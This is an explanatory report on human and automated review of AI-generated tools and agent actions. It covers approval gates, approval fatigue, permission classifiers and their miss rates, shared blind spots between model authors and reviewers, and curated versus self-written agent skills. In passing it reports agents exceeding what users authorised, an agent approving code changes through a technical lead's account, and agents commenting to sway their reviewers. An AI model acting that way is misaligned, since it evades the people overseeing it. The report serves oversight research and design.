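At five minutes per program, reviewing 15,000 programs would take 1,250 hours and reviewing 50,000 would take almost 4,200. Spending two hours on each of the 44 tools would take 88 hours. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 developers at five companies and found that they spent a median of about three hours a week reviewing code. At that rate, 1,250 hours is a week's reviewing for more than 400 developers. Five minutes is also a long wait on a dock where a fault can spread within minutes.

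The main practical argument for reviewing at build time is that there is much less code to read, so people can read it carefully. This holds only if many requests use the same functions. If 5,000 requests needed 5,000 different functions, turning each one into a tool would save no reviewing.

The calculation also assumes that the alternative is to read every run-time program, but a reviewer could read a sample. A 1% sample would be 150 to 500 programs, which is manageable. If 1% of 15,000 programs were wrong, a random sample of 150 would contain one or two of the 150 faulty programs, and correcting those would leave nearly all the others uncorrected. The sample would still help estimate the error rate, and it might reveal a misunderstanding that clearer instructions could fix.

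Sampling works better with fixed tools. If a tool gives a wrong answer in one call out of a hundred, a sample of 150 calls has about a 78% chance (1 − 0.99^150) of including at least one wrong answer. If the reviewer recognises the error, one correction fixes the tool for every later call. But sampling requires a log, and only 20% of developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they log or audit their agents' actions.

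### A workable review gate

Suppose the factory manager often asks which machines came within five per cent of their threshold, and an LLM has drafted a tool to answer. The submission to the reviewers could look like this:

| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| Specification | List machines whose highest hourly error count was from 95% to 100% of the threshold, including both ends. Use factory time. List missing readings separately. |
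| Code | The function, with the exact version of every package it uses |
| Tests | For a threshold of 100: include 95 and 100, exclude 94 and 101. The production manager supplied these answers. |
| Permissions | Read error counts and thresholds; no other access |
| Similar tools | `machines_over_threshold`, which lists only machines above the threshold |

The submission should state where the expected answers came from, because reviewers may otherwise trust the tests too much. Developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues often treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. With the list of similar tools, reviewers can also choose to reject the new tool and add a margin setting to the existing one.

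The production manager should approve the specification and the expected answers, because the manager knows what "close to the threshold" should mean. A developer who did not produce the code should approve the code and its permissions. If a tool can change something, for example by stopping a machine, the person responsible for the machines should approve it too. The approvers also need accounts that the agent cannot use. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) found that 71 of 263 code changes at a startup had no approval except one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account.

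**Grounds for rejection.** Several of the defects on Abdo and Brom's lists would also be good reasons to reject a tool, and the risks of duplication and excess access add two more:

- The specification leaves open a choice that the code then makes.
- A requirement is too vague to test.
- A test cannot run as written.
- The tool asks for access that its task does not need.
- An existing tool does the job, or could with a small change.

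After reviewers reject generated code, they should see exactly what changed in the next version. Dhanorkar's interviewees felt they had to reread everything after each correction, because the agent might have altered unrelated code.

People should review a tool again whenever its code, specification, permissions, package versions or data format change, or when an unusual pattern appears in its logs. Amazon stores each site's alarm thresholds outside the code, so a site can adjust one without a new version of the tool. This avoids a code review, but a wrong threshold can do as much harm as a wrong line of code, so someone should approve threshold changes too.

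If a manager urgently needs an answer at two in the morning and no tool provides it, the agent could write code, run it in a sandbox with read-only access, and label the answer as unreviewed. Developers can submit the code for review the next day if the question is likely to come up again.

Urgent actions need more care than urgent questions. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes that an accountable person decide in advance which actions a system may take without approval, and within what limits. People must be able to reverse these actions soon enough to avoid serious harm, and must audit them afterwards. The system needs approval for any other action, and does not take it if there is no time to get approval.

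### Approval before code runs

*Advanced Tool Learning and Selection System (ATLASS)*, by Haque, Williams and colleagues, describes a system in which a person must check generated Python code before it runs. The system divides a request into subtasks, looks for suitable tools in its database and writes any that are missing. Once a tool works, the system stores it for later requests.

The reviewer sees the code in time to prevent damage and knows which request it is for. But ATLASS runs each draft to test it, so if every draft needs approval, a person might have to read several failed versions of one tool. The user is also waiting for an answer, which pressures the reviewer to hurry. If stored tools did not need approval again, interruptions would become rarer as the library grew, and the design would become more like build-time review.

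An LLM judge rated 83.87% of the tools' outputs correct on 492 questions that Haque and colleagues wrote themselves. Roughly one in six was wrong, but they do not report how many such faults people caught. They acknowledge that checking everything may not work for large volumes or real-time use. They plan to add automated code analysis, a sandbox and a trust score, so that a person reviews only code above a certain level of risk.

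### Verification that developers can run themselves

Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues built a coding assistant for the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO that separates checking code from generating it (*Generation and Verification*, October 2026). Its three tools are `generate`, `edit` and `verify`. The agent can call `verify`, but developers can also run it themselves on any code, including their own. The researchers argue that the model that wrote a piece of code is poorly suited to judge whether that code needs checking.

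They measured how often code broke rules inspired by automotive standards, using 822 functions kept out of the models' training data. Under the C rules, AUMOVIO's human-written production code averaged 2.45 violations per function, while code from the five model configurations averaged 1.22 to 1.80. In C++, AUMOVIO's code had fewer violations, averaging 0.84 compared with 1.25 to 2.88 for the models.

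The C result does not show that the models wrote safer code. The checker looks for patterns in the text of one function at a time. One rule requires a function to confirm that an input exists before using it. Engineers often omit this check when another part of the program has already made it, but the checker still counts a violation. The models had received the same rules in their instructions, so they added these checks everywhere. In a car's small computers, unnecessary checks take up memory and make timing harder to predict. Even a checker that is separate from the code's author can therefore give code a better score for including them.

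The team also ran a two-week trial with nine developers on live projects. When asked which tool they used most, developers chose `verify` four times and each of the others three times, too small a difference to mean much. They also used `verify` on code people had written, which is more informative. One of the nine said the assistant's code always followed the rules, and five said it did most of the time. These are survey answers from volunteers. The researchers did not record how developers used the tools, test whether the generated code worked, or measure whether `verify` helped anyone find a real fault.

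If developers start a check themselves, the agent can't skip it, but a busy developer still can. A review gate should run the check on every submission. Developers can also run it while they are writing.

### When one model family writes, tests and reviews

A check provides less protection if the reviewer tends to miss the mistakes that the author tends to make. Ghanem therefore treats independence as a measurable property of a particular author-reviewer pair.

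Suppose half of the factory's tools are easy to write and half are hard, perhaps because their specifications are ambiguous. A model writes faulty code for 2% of the easy tools and 18% of the hard ones, an average of 10%. An AI reviewer misses 10% of faults in easy tools and 50% in hard ones, an average of 30%. Multiplying the averages suggests that 3% of all tools will be faulty and get through. The actual share is

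½ × (0.02 × 0.10) + ½ × (0.18 × 0.50) = 0.046, or 4.6%.

More faults get through because the author and the reviewer struggle with the same tools. In general, if *b* is the author's chance of making a fault and *t* is the reviewer's chance of missing it, the share that gets through is

average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*.

The covariance is positive when *b* and *t* tend to be high on the same tasks. Here it is 1.6 percentage points.

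A team can measure the problem by comparing how often the reviewer misses the author's faults with how often it misses faults planted from another source. In this example, the reviewer misses 46% of the author's faults and 30% of planted ones spread evenly over easy and hard tools. The ratio is about 1.5, and a ratio of 1 would indicate independence.

Human programmers also find the same things difficult, so some overlap is normal. Ghanem expects more of it when the author and reviewer come from the same model family, because they learned from similar data. A pattern that looks normal to the author will probably look normal to the reviewer. Some developers surveyed by Dorner and colleagues had the same worry about using AI to both write and review code.

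Using a model from another company only partly helps, since companies train on much of the same public code. Ghanem cites an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which coding agents wrote 48 versions of one program. Taking a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, but many versions still failed on the same inputs, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous.

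Conventional tools, such as security scanners and type checkers, do not share a language model's tendencies, so they provide a more independent check on the faults they cover, but they cannot determine whether the specification is right.

A human reviewer who reads a model's verdict first may adopt it instead of judging independently, so Ghanem recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the verdict. AI reviewers may need similar protection. In Abdo and Brom's transcripts, 39 of 81 requests to the reviewer included comments from the agent in charge, such as claims that it had already fixed earlier problems.

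Ghanem's article makes an argument and proposes a method of measurement, but it reports no new experiment. Its central claim is that models from one family share blind spots across writing, defending and attacking software. Studies of generated programs and of models judging other models support the general idea, but nobody has yet measured whether this specific claim holds.

### What people are still needed for

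According to Ghanem, other models and conventional tools can take over much of the checking, so a person need not approve everything. People keep three narrower responsibilities. They decide what the system is supposed to do, since no automated check can settle what the factory manager should count as a problem. A named person also answers for the results. Current law and governance require this, though it isn't technically necessary, and Ghanem accepts that the requirement could change. Finally, someone must be able to stop the system from outside, in case an attacker has compromised the models that run its internal checks. A simple monitoring program can trigger the stop, but a person has to choose the program's limits.

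Whether a person should also approve individual actions depends on how much harm a mistake could do, whether it can be undone, how much time there is, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the inputs. `machines_over_threshold` only reads data, so it can run without approval while someone audits a sample of its logs. `stop_machine` could ruin a batch of parts. A reviewer can check at build time that its code stops the right machine, but not whether the machine should stop at a given moment, so a person should approve each use when there is time. Ghanem designed these criteria for software security and warns that physical systems, where many actions cannot be undone, would need separate treatment.

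When people have to approve a long stream of mostly harmless actions, they stop checking them properly. Ghanem predicts that, at high volumes, auditing a sample of actions within strict limits would catch more errors than asking a person to approve every one. The prediction draws on earlier research into how people monitor reliable machines, and Ghanem has not tested it on agents.

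## How often does human review catch bad code?

A review gate's usefulness depends on how many faults its reviewers notice. Researchers measure this by planting known faults in code, giving it to reviewers who don't know where the faults are, and counting how many they find. They plant the faults because otherwise nobody would know how many the reviewers missed.

### Why an approval rate shows little

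Suppose developers submit 1,000 tools for the factory's agent, and 50 of them are faulty. The reviewers catch 60% of the faulty tools and wrongly reject 10% of the good ones.

| | Faulty | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Rejected | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Approved | 20 | 855 | 875 |

Review reduced the share of faulty tools from 5% of those submitted to 2.3% of those approved (20 of 875). However, about three quarters of the rejected tools were good, and developers will waste time on them. A fair assessment therefore needs the detection rate (60%), the false rejection rate (10%), the time per tool and the share of approved tools that are faulty. That last figure also depends on the quality of the submissions. If 200 of the 1,000 tools were faulty, the same reviewers would approve 80 faulty tools and 720 good ones, so 10% of the approved tools would be faulty.

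The approval rate in the first example is 87.5%. A reviewer who rejected 125 tools at random would have the same approval rate, but about 44 of the approved tools would be faulty instead of 20.

Companies often have only approval rates, which they can calculate from the clicks their software records. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Many users may approve prompts by reflex, as Anthropic suspects, but careful users would also approve 97% if only 3% of the commands deserved refusal. The rejection rate for plans is also hard to interpret, since people can reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach.

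Low scrutiny of individual approval prompts doesn't always mean low scrutiny overall. According to usage data cited by Wu and colleagues, experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often.

### Approving single commands

To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

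The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Anthropic's classifier, a language model that judges actions before the agent takes them, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

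Developers might do better on their own work, since the testers had no personal files to lose. Nobody had told the testers to look for danger, either. Such an instruction can matter a great deal, at least for models. The models that Shao and colleagues tested rarely refused malicious projects until the researchers told them to assess safety.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It makes both the agent and the classifier, and it published the figures while announcing that auto mode, which uses the classifier in place of most prompts, would become the default. The announcement doesn't include the share of harmless commands that the classifier blocked in the experiment. Without that share, readers can't tell how well the classifier distinguishes dangerous commands from harmless ones, since a classifier that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053 dangerous commands.

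An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports both false blocks and misses. Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The classifier has two stages, a fast filter and a slower check of whatever the filter flags.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed |
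|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower check can only release actions that the filter has flagged. It releases most of the harmless ones but also some of the dangerous ones. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer false blocks. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The article says the classifier should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

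Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, using tasks that deliberately left unclear how far the agent was allowed to go. Auto mode missed most of the actions that went too far, partly because it lets the agent edit files inside a project without consulting the classifier. Ji and colleagues do not dispute Anthropic's figures and attribute the difference to the kind of task they chose.

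Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. By mid-November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

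People did much better in an experiment with everyday tasks, described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026; not the Yan who worked on RADAR). In one group, 34 people without software backgrounds approved or denied each of an agent's 18 actions during a simulated day. Seven actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. The participants blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions the tasks required.

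Many of the misses were harmless. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as an error because nobody had asked for it. Without that action, the detection rate would be about 68%. Participants averaged about eight seconds per action. Yan's prompts used plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, whereas Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command in a long series. Either difference could explain much of the gap in detection.

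Both experiments measured how people approve single actions at run time, often within seconds, so the 13.6% figure is a poor estimate of the share of faulty tools a reviewer would catch at build time.

### How attention declines

Approval fatigue is the tendency to give each approval request less attention as requests accumulate. People may also stop reading them altogether. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about 48% of people using Claude Code from the command line had set rules that let it run any shell command, or any program in a language such as Python, without asking.

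*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had chosen to approve everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command, such as `python3 setup.py`, but not what it would do to the files, so paying more attention to the prompt would not have helped much. Some reports involved both problems.

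Showing fewer prompts may not alone make people more careful. Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money, and chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet they approved 66.8% of the out-of-bounds actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every action. The rules affected which actions each person saw, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but the group with rules also blocked fewer out-of-bounds actions overall.

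Code reviewers also become more willing to approve agents' work over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller, and approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period.

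Yu and colleagues think habit and a growing workload explain this better than justified trust. But they didn't measure the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the study. If the code improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more of it and comment less. The study planted no faults in the code, so its data can't separate these explanations.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. How closely participants checked an agent depended on how much they trusted it, how important the task was and how much time they had. The researchers warn designers of permission systems not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

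### Reviewing whole functions and changes

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often people catch faulty tools before an agent can use them. The closest evidence on human reviewers comes from ordinary code review.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 faults in 12 programs of 75 to 528 lines. The programs came with tests of their basic functions. Twenty-nine developers did 72 reviews, some unaided and some starting from a review written by GPT-4. Unaided reviewers found a median of 50% of the planted faults and took an average of 42 minutes per program.

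That 50% is at best a rough guide to how well the factory's reviewers would do. Most of the planted faults concerned structure, documentation or efficiency, and only a minority made the program behave wrongly. The sample was small, and people had written the original programs. If reviewers in the factory example caught 50% of faulty tools instead of 60%, 25 of the 880 approved tools (2.8%) would be faulty.

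In a 2026 experiment, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*) asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed correction to a piece of code. Participants accepted wrong corrections more often when the code was complex. Whether a label attributed the correction to a person or an AI had no statistically supported effect.

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written changes. If they were still uncertain at the end of a review, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

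Their behaviour may differ less than these answers suggest. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of which was falsely labelled "AI-generated". Reviewers looked at the labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for the more complex pieces. But their eyes moved across it in jumps of similar length, which the researchers interpreted as reading it no more thoroughly. The code contained planted faults, but the researchers did not count how many of them the reviewers found.

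A much larger study, *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), gave students AI-generated code with small planted bugs. The 917 students completed 2,636 sessions, of which 89.57% ended in success. That success rate does not measure how often students spotted a bug by reading the code, as a reviewer must.

The closest thing to a test of a review step for agent-written tools used AI reviewers. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes agents that extend their own scientific toolkit. Automated checks and a review by another model together stopped 64 of 65 planted defects. Without one of the reviewing models, most of the defects got into the toolkit.

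The researchers also submitted 69 changes without planted defects to measure false rejections. The reviewing models rejected some of these, although most of their objections pointed to real weaknesses in the code or its tests. The researchers then checked why the main reviewing model had rejected each defective change, and found that it had identified the planted defect in 44 of 46 cases. Studies of human reviewers need a similar check, because someone may reject a faulty tool over a badly named variable without noticing the fault, and the developer may then fix only the name.

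### Automation bias and ways to reduce it

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's suggestions. A reviewer may accept a wrong suggestion or stop looking for problems the system did not flag.

Tufano and colleagues found signs of this in their experiment. GPT-4's reviews had identified 42% of the planted faults on average. Developers who started from those reviews found a median of 50%, the same as developers who worked alone. Those given a review kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 had raised and mostly commented on the lines it had pointed out, while those who worked alone commented on a wider range of lines. Starting from an AI review didn't save time either, since developers had to read and check its comments.

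Tufano and colleagues recommend that people finish their own review before they see the automated one, much as Ghanem does. They did not test this order, but it should preserve the wider search that unaided reviewers made, and the AI can still point out faults the person missed. GPT-4 is now an old model. A better one would raise more of the important issues but could also make reviewers less inclined to look for the rest.

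Controlled experiments show that reviewers are more effective on small code changes than on large ones, and the result on complexity from Singh and colleagues is consistent with this. These findings favour build-time review of tools, because a tool is often a single function. Splitting a large change into pieces may help less, because someone still has to check that the pieces work together.

**Specifications, tests and checklists** can give reviewers information that isn't in the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes an experiment with functions that were wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. For example, one applied a flat tax rate where the law uses brackets. AI reviewers caught anywhere from none to all of these bugs, depending on how obscure the convention was. A human reviewer who doesn't know the convention has the same difficulty. A checklist item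 such as "compare the tax calculation with the official brackets", or a test with a known answer, would direct the reviewer to the fault.

The evidence that these aids improve human review is weaker than the reasoning behind them. Neither experiment shows how much tests help, because Tufano and colleagues gave them to every reviewer and Khojah and colleagues gave them to none. Neither experiment compared reviewers with and without a checklist.

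### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose the factory sends the 875 approved tools to a second reviewer, who also catches 60% of faulty tools and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. If the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, the second catches 12 of the remaining 20 faulty tools and leaves eight, but also rejects about 85 more good tools.

Now suppose that neither reviewer would notice 14 of the original 50 faults, perhaps because both misunderstand the specification in the same way. Each catches five sixths of the other 36, so each would still catch 30 of the 50 alone. The 20 faulty tools left after the first review are the 14 that neither reviewer can recognise and six others. The second reviewer catches five of those six, leaving 15 faulty tools.

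| Second reviewer | Faulty tools approved | Good tools approved | Share of approved tools that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Makes independent mistakes | 8 | about 770 | 1.0% |
| Shares 14 blind spots | 15 | about 770 | 1.9% |
| Misses everything the first missed | 20 | about 770 | 2.5% |

In the last case, the second reviewer removes good tools but no faulty ones, so the review takes time and leaves the library slightly worse, with a higher share of faulty tools.

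In Anthropic's experiment, requiring both the classifier and the tester to approve each command would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped six of those (5%). They stopped 137 of the 937 that the classifier caught (15%), so they did worse on the commands it missed.

Repeating a review with the same model can add even less. One function in *The Specification as Quality Gate* used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between known points. All five AI reviews of the function missed this bug and declared the code correct, though they complained that it assumed the data were sorted.

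A second reviewer is most useful when they know something the first does not. After one developer has read a factory tool's code, a production manager who compares the tool's answers with known results from ten past days will probably catch more of the remaining faults than another developer reading the same code.

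## Do agents perform better with curated tools or with tools they write themselves?

Agents usually do better with material that people have written and checked than with material they write for themselves before starting a task. But agents that write and revise tools while they work have done well too, and in one direct comparison a strong agent did just as well without tools. Most of this evidence is about skills, many of which contain no code, so it applies only indirectly to tools.

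### Curated and self-written skills in SkillsBench

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) measured how much skills help agents on 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Automatic tests checked whether the agent passed each task. The latest version evaluated 18 configurations, each pairing a model with a harness (the software that runs the agent loop). Each configuration attempted every task three times without skills and three times with curated skills, which contributors had written or selected for that kind of task.

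Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 configurations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

The skills helped most when they contained specialist knowledge that the models did not apply unprompted. One task was to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without skills, agents tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and passed 1.9% of the time. With the curated skill, which gave the US Geological Survey's standard method and the function calls for it, the pass rate rose to 68.5%. Gains were smaller in software engineering (11.6 points) and mathematics (9.7 points), where models already have strong knowledge.

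The average gain of 16.6 points is probably higher than most users would see. Reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and the researchers chose skills from the top quarter for quality and gave agents ones that suited the task. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, agents had to search a collection of 34,000 public skills instead. The benefit shrank as conditions became more realistic, and in the hardest settings pass rates came close to those of agents with no skills.

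Li and colleagues also tested self-written skills on three configurations. In one session, an agent looked at the task and wrote skills for it, but was told not to solve it. In a new session, with no memory of the first, the agent then attempted the task with only those skills.

| Configuration | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
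| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents' success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with skills they wrote themselves than with no skills. A few of the runs with self-written skills are missing, but even if all of them had succeeded, the rates would be at most about one point higher for Claude Code and Codex and three points higher for Gemini CLI, still well below the rates without skills.

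### Why the self-written skills did harm

To find the causes, Li and colleagues read the records of selected attempts, mostly ones where the conditions gave very different results. They found three problems:

- **Agents did not use the skills.** In 10 of 12 records from Codex and Gemini CLI, the second session never opened or mentioned them.
- **Writing the skills used up the attempt.** With Claude Code, both sessions shared one trial. In a task about converting a 3D model, the first session produced a correct file, but only in a temporary folder because its instructions forbade solving the task. The trial ended before the second session delivered anything.
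- **Some skills were confidently wrong.** In a task about the mass of a scanned object, the self-written skill warned that the measurements were in millimetres and included a script that converted them. The second session ran the script without question and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The curated skill warned against assuming millimetres.

These findings don't fully explain the deficit. An agent that never opens a skill should do about as well as an agent without one, so the unused skills cannot account for an 11-point fall. The millimetre case is also less clear than it looks, because the researchers later changed that task's test to accept the millimetre interpretation.

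In the clearest case where a self-written skill helped, the skill contained the answer. The first session had inspected the same app that the second had to repair, and the skill listed the exact faulty components, so it would be useless for repairing any other app.

The February 2026 version of the benchmark reported a deficit of only 1.3 points. *CoEvoSkills* (2026) says that the agent in that version wrote one to five documents in a single pass before solving the task. The later procedure added a handover between sessions, which created a risk that the second session would ignore the skills. The larger deficit may therefore reflect the handover as much as the quality of the skills. The models and tasks also changed between versions. In both versions, however, skills that the agent wrote in advance did not bring the benefit of curated ones.

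### Other tests of skills written in advance

*FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) found that self-written skills had almost no effect on 12 kinds of investment task, such as choosing a portfolio or estimating losses in a market crash. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents averaged 0.366 without skills, 0.371 with skills they wrote at the start of the task, and 0.528 with curated ones. These averages exclude one of the nine models, which scored zero throughout.

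The agents opened their own skills in 97.7% of these attempts, so a failure to open them cannot explain the result. Bek and colleagues suggest two other reasons: nobody had validated the instructions, and writing them used up some of the 12 turns allowed for each task. Self-written skills also doubled median token use, from about 20,000 to 40,000.

The curated packages included tested scripts, while agents without skills had no finance tools at all. This gave the packages an unfair advantage in a test of written advice, but it makes the study more relevant to a comparison of code tools. Gains were largest where a script did the calculation. The score for unconstrained portfolio optimisation rose from 0.247 to 0.719, while the score for extracting standard figures from company accounts did not improve.

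Part of the reason is that models can make errors when they copy data. Choosing a portfolio of 30 shares requires a table of 900 numbers that describes how the shares' returns vary together. A model that copies this table into a tool call may alter the last few digits of some numbers, which can change the best portfolio. The curated scripts avoided this by taking the numbers directly from the task data. Good instructions alone would not have prevented the copying errors.

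Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, tested the content of model-written skills more directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one skill for each of four kinds of data work, and Huang put the full text before every matching task so that the models didn't have to find it. Across 56 tasks and nine model configurations, the pass rate was 68.3% without a skill and 67.5% with one. With an irrelevant text of the same length, about setting up office supplies, it was 66.9%. None of these differences is large enough to rule out chance.

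The skills mostly repeated information the models already had, and sometimes their general advice conflicted with the task. One task was to replace missing ages with the median age. The skill's advice was to fill gaps in such columns with the previous value, and the output followed that advice. The largest fall, from 57.1% to 50.8%, was in data preparation, which included this task.

The models in Huang's study date from 2025 or earlier and could not run code. The study also did not include a human-written skill for comparison, so it does not show whether expert advice would have raised scores on these tasks.

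### Skills written after a successful run

Self-written skills did help when agents solved a task first and wrote the skill afterwards. In *MUSE-Autoskill*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this order on 75 of the SkillsBench tasks, using GPT-5.5 for all agents. When an agent produced a usable solution, it turned the record of that run into a skill. The researchers then gave the agent that skill and ran the same task five more times.

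| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE-Autoskill | 46.95% | 53.42% | 59.67% |
| Codex | 44.80% | 47.52% | 57.58% |
| Claude Code | 42.43% | 44.27% | 56.15% |

MUSE-Autoskill, the researchers' own agent, managed to write skills for 47 of the 75 tasks. On those 47, its skills scored 85.24%, compared with 81.17% for the human-written ones. Without skills, the agent scored 74.92%.

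The human-written skills led overall because of the other 28 tasks. The published averages imply that, without skills, the agent scored zero on every one of them. With human-written skills, its average on the 28 was

(75 × 59.67% − 47 × 81.17%) ÷ 28 ≈ 24%.

A skill made from a successful run can help an agent repeat that success more reliably, but the agent has to succeed once before it can write the skill. People could supply knowledge for tasks that the agent had never solved.

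Lin and colleagues acknowledge that retesting a skill on the task it came from may overstate its value. They found no stored answers in MUSE-Autoskill's skills, but some skills contained file names or number ranges from the original run. One skill for controlling a heating system relied on a calibration that had worked once, and the agent's score on that task fell from 80% to 20%.

On a second benchmark of 100 task instances, MUSE-Autoskill scored 43% without skills, 48% with its own skills and 72% with human-written ones. It attempted each instance only once, so the five-point gain from its own skills could be due to chance, but the 24-point lead of human-written skills over its own is too large to be.

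Lin and colleagues found that 65.1% of the human-written skill packages and 90% of MUSE-Autoskill's contained only instructions and no code. The results are therefore better evidence about who should write instructions than about who should write code.

### Hand-written tools, generated tools and no tools

*BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* compares actual code tools on 514 test questions about digital building models, such as how many walls a floor has or how much concrete a building contains. Every agent could write and run its own Python code over several rounds. Some also had hand-written tools, generated tools, or a search system that supplied extracts from a software library's documentation.

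A pipeline had generated the tools in advance, using a separate set of questions with known answers. When an agent answered a question correctly, the pipeline looked for reusable steps in its code and turned them into a function. It then reran the question with the new function and kept the function only if it helped. The library could hold at most 16 tools, so the pipeline removed the least useful ones to make room for new ones.

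| Help provided | Stronger model (GLM-4.7) | Weaker model (GLM-4.5 Air) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 25.7% |
| Documentation | 56.6% | 30.6% |
| Hand-written tools | 55.4% | 15.4% |
| Generated tools | 55.4% | 23.8% |

None of the help made a measurable difference for the stronger model. The weaker model did much worse with hand-written tools. It kept calling them without making progress until it ran out of rounds, and it left half of the questions unanswered. Generated tools did less harm, but were still no better than having no tools.

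The researchers attribute this to the variety of the data. A building model may store a door's width as `Width`, `Rough Width`, `NominalWidth` or `Breite (B)`, depending on the designer's software and language. A function written for one of these names fails on the others, whereas an agent that writes its own code can look at the data first and adjust. The team's previous system, which had 29 hand-written tools and could not write code, had the same difficulty. Incorrect tools caused 25% of its failures, and missing tools caused another 20%.

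By contrast, the agent in Amazon's alarm system makes the same decisions from the same data sources thousands of times. The building researchers likewise expect generated tools to work better where data follow a consistent structure, as in checks against building regulations. Unreviewed tools often contain security weaknesses even when they give correct answers.

### Tools written during the task

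Software engineering provides the best case for letting agents make their own tools. *Live-SWE-agent* (November 2025) describes an agent that starts with only a command line. Its instructions allow it to write scripts as tools for any purpose, even if they aren't useful for other tasks. After every step, it is prompted to reflect on its progress and decide whether a new tool would help.

On 50 problems from real software projects, Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 62% with the command line alone and 76% when it made its own tools. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731 problems, the tool-making agent solved 45.8% with tools that nobody had prepared or reviewed. An agent with the same model and hand-made tools for viewing and editing files solved 43.6%, and its developers had written almost 7,000 lines of code for it.

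One argument for letting agents write their own tools is that nobody can write the best ones in advance, because an agent discovers what it needs while working on the problem. For example, an agent may need to read an unusual file format even if the initial description of the fault didn't suggest it. An agent that makes its own tools can also change them as it learns more.

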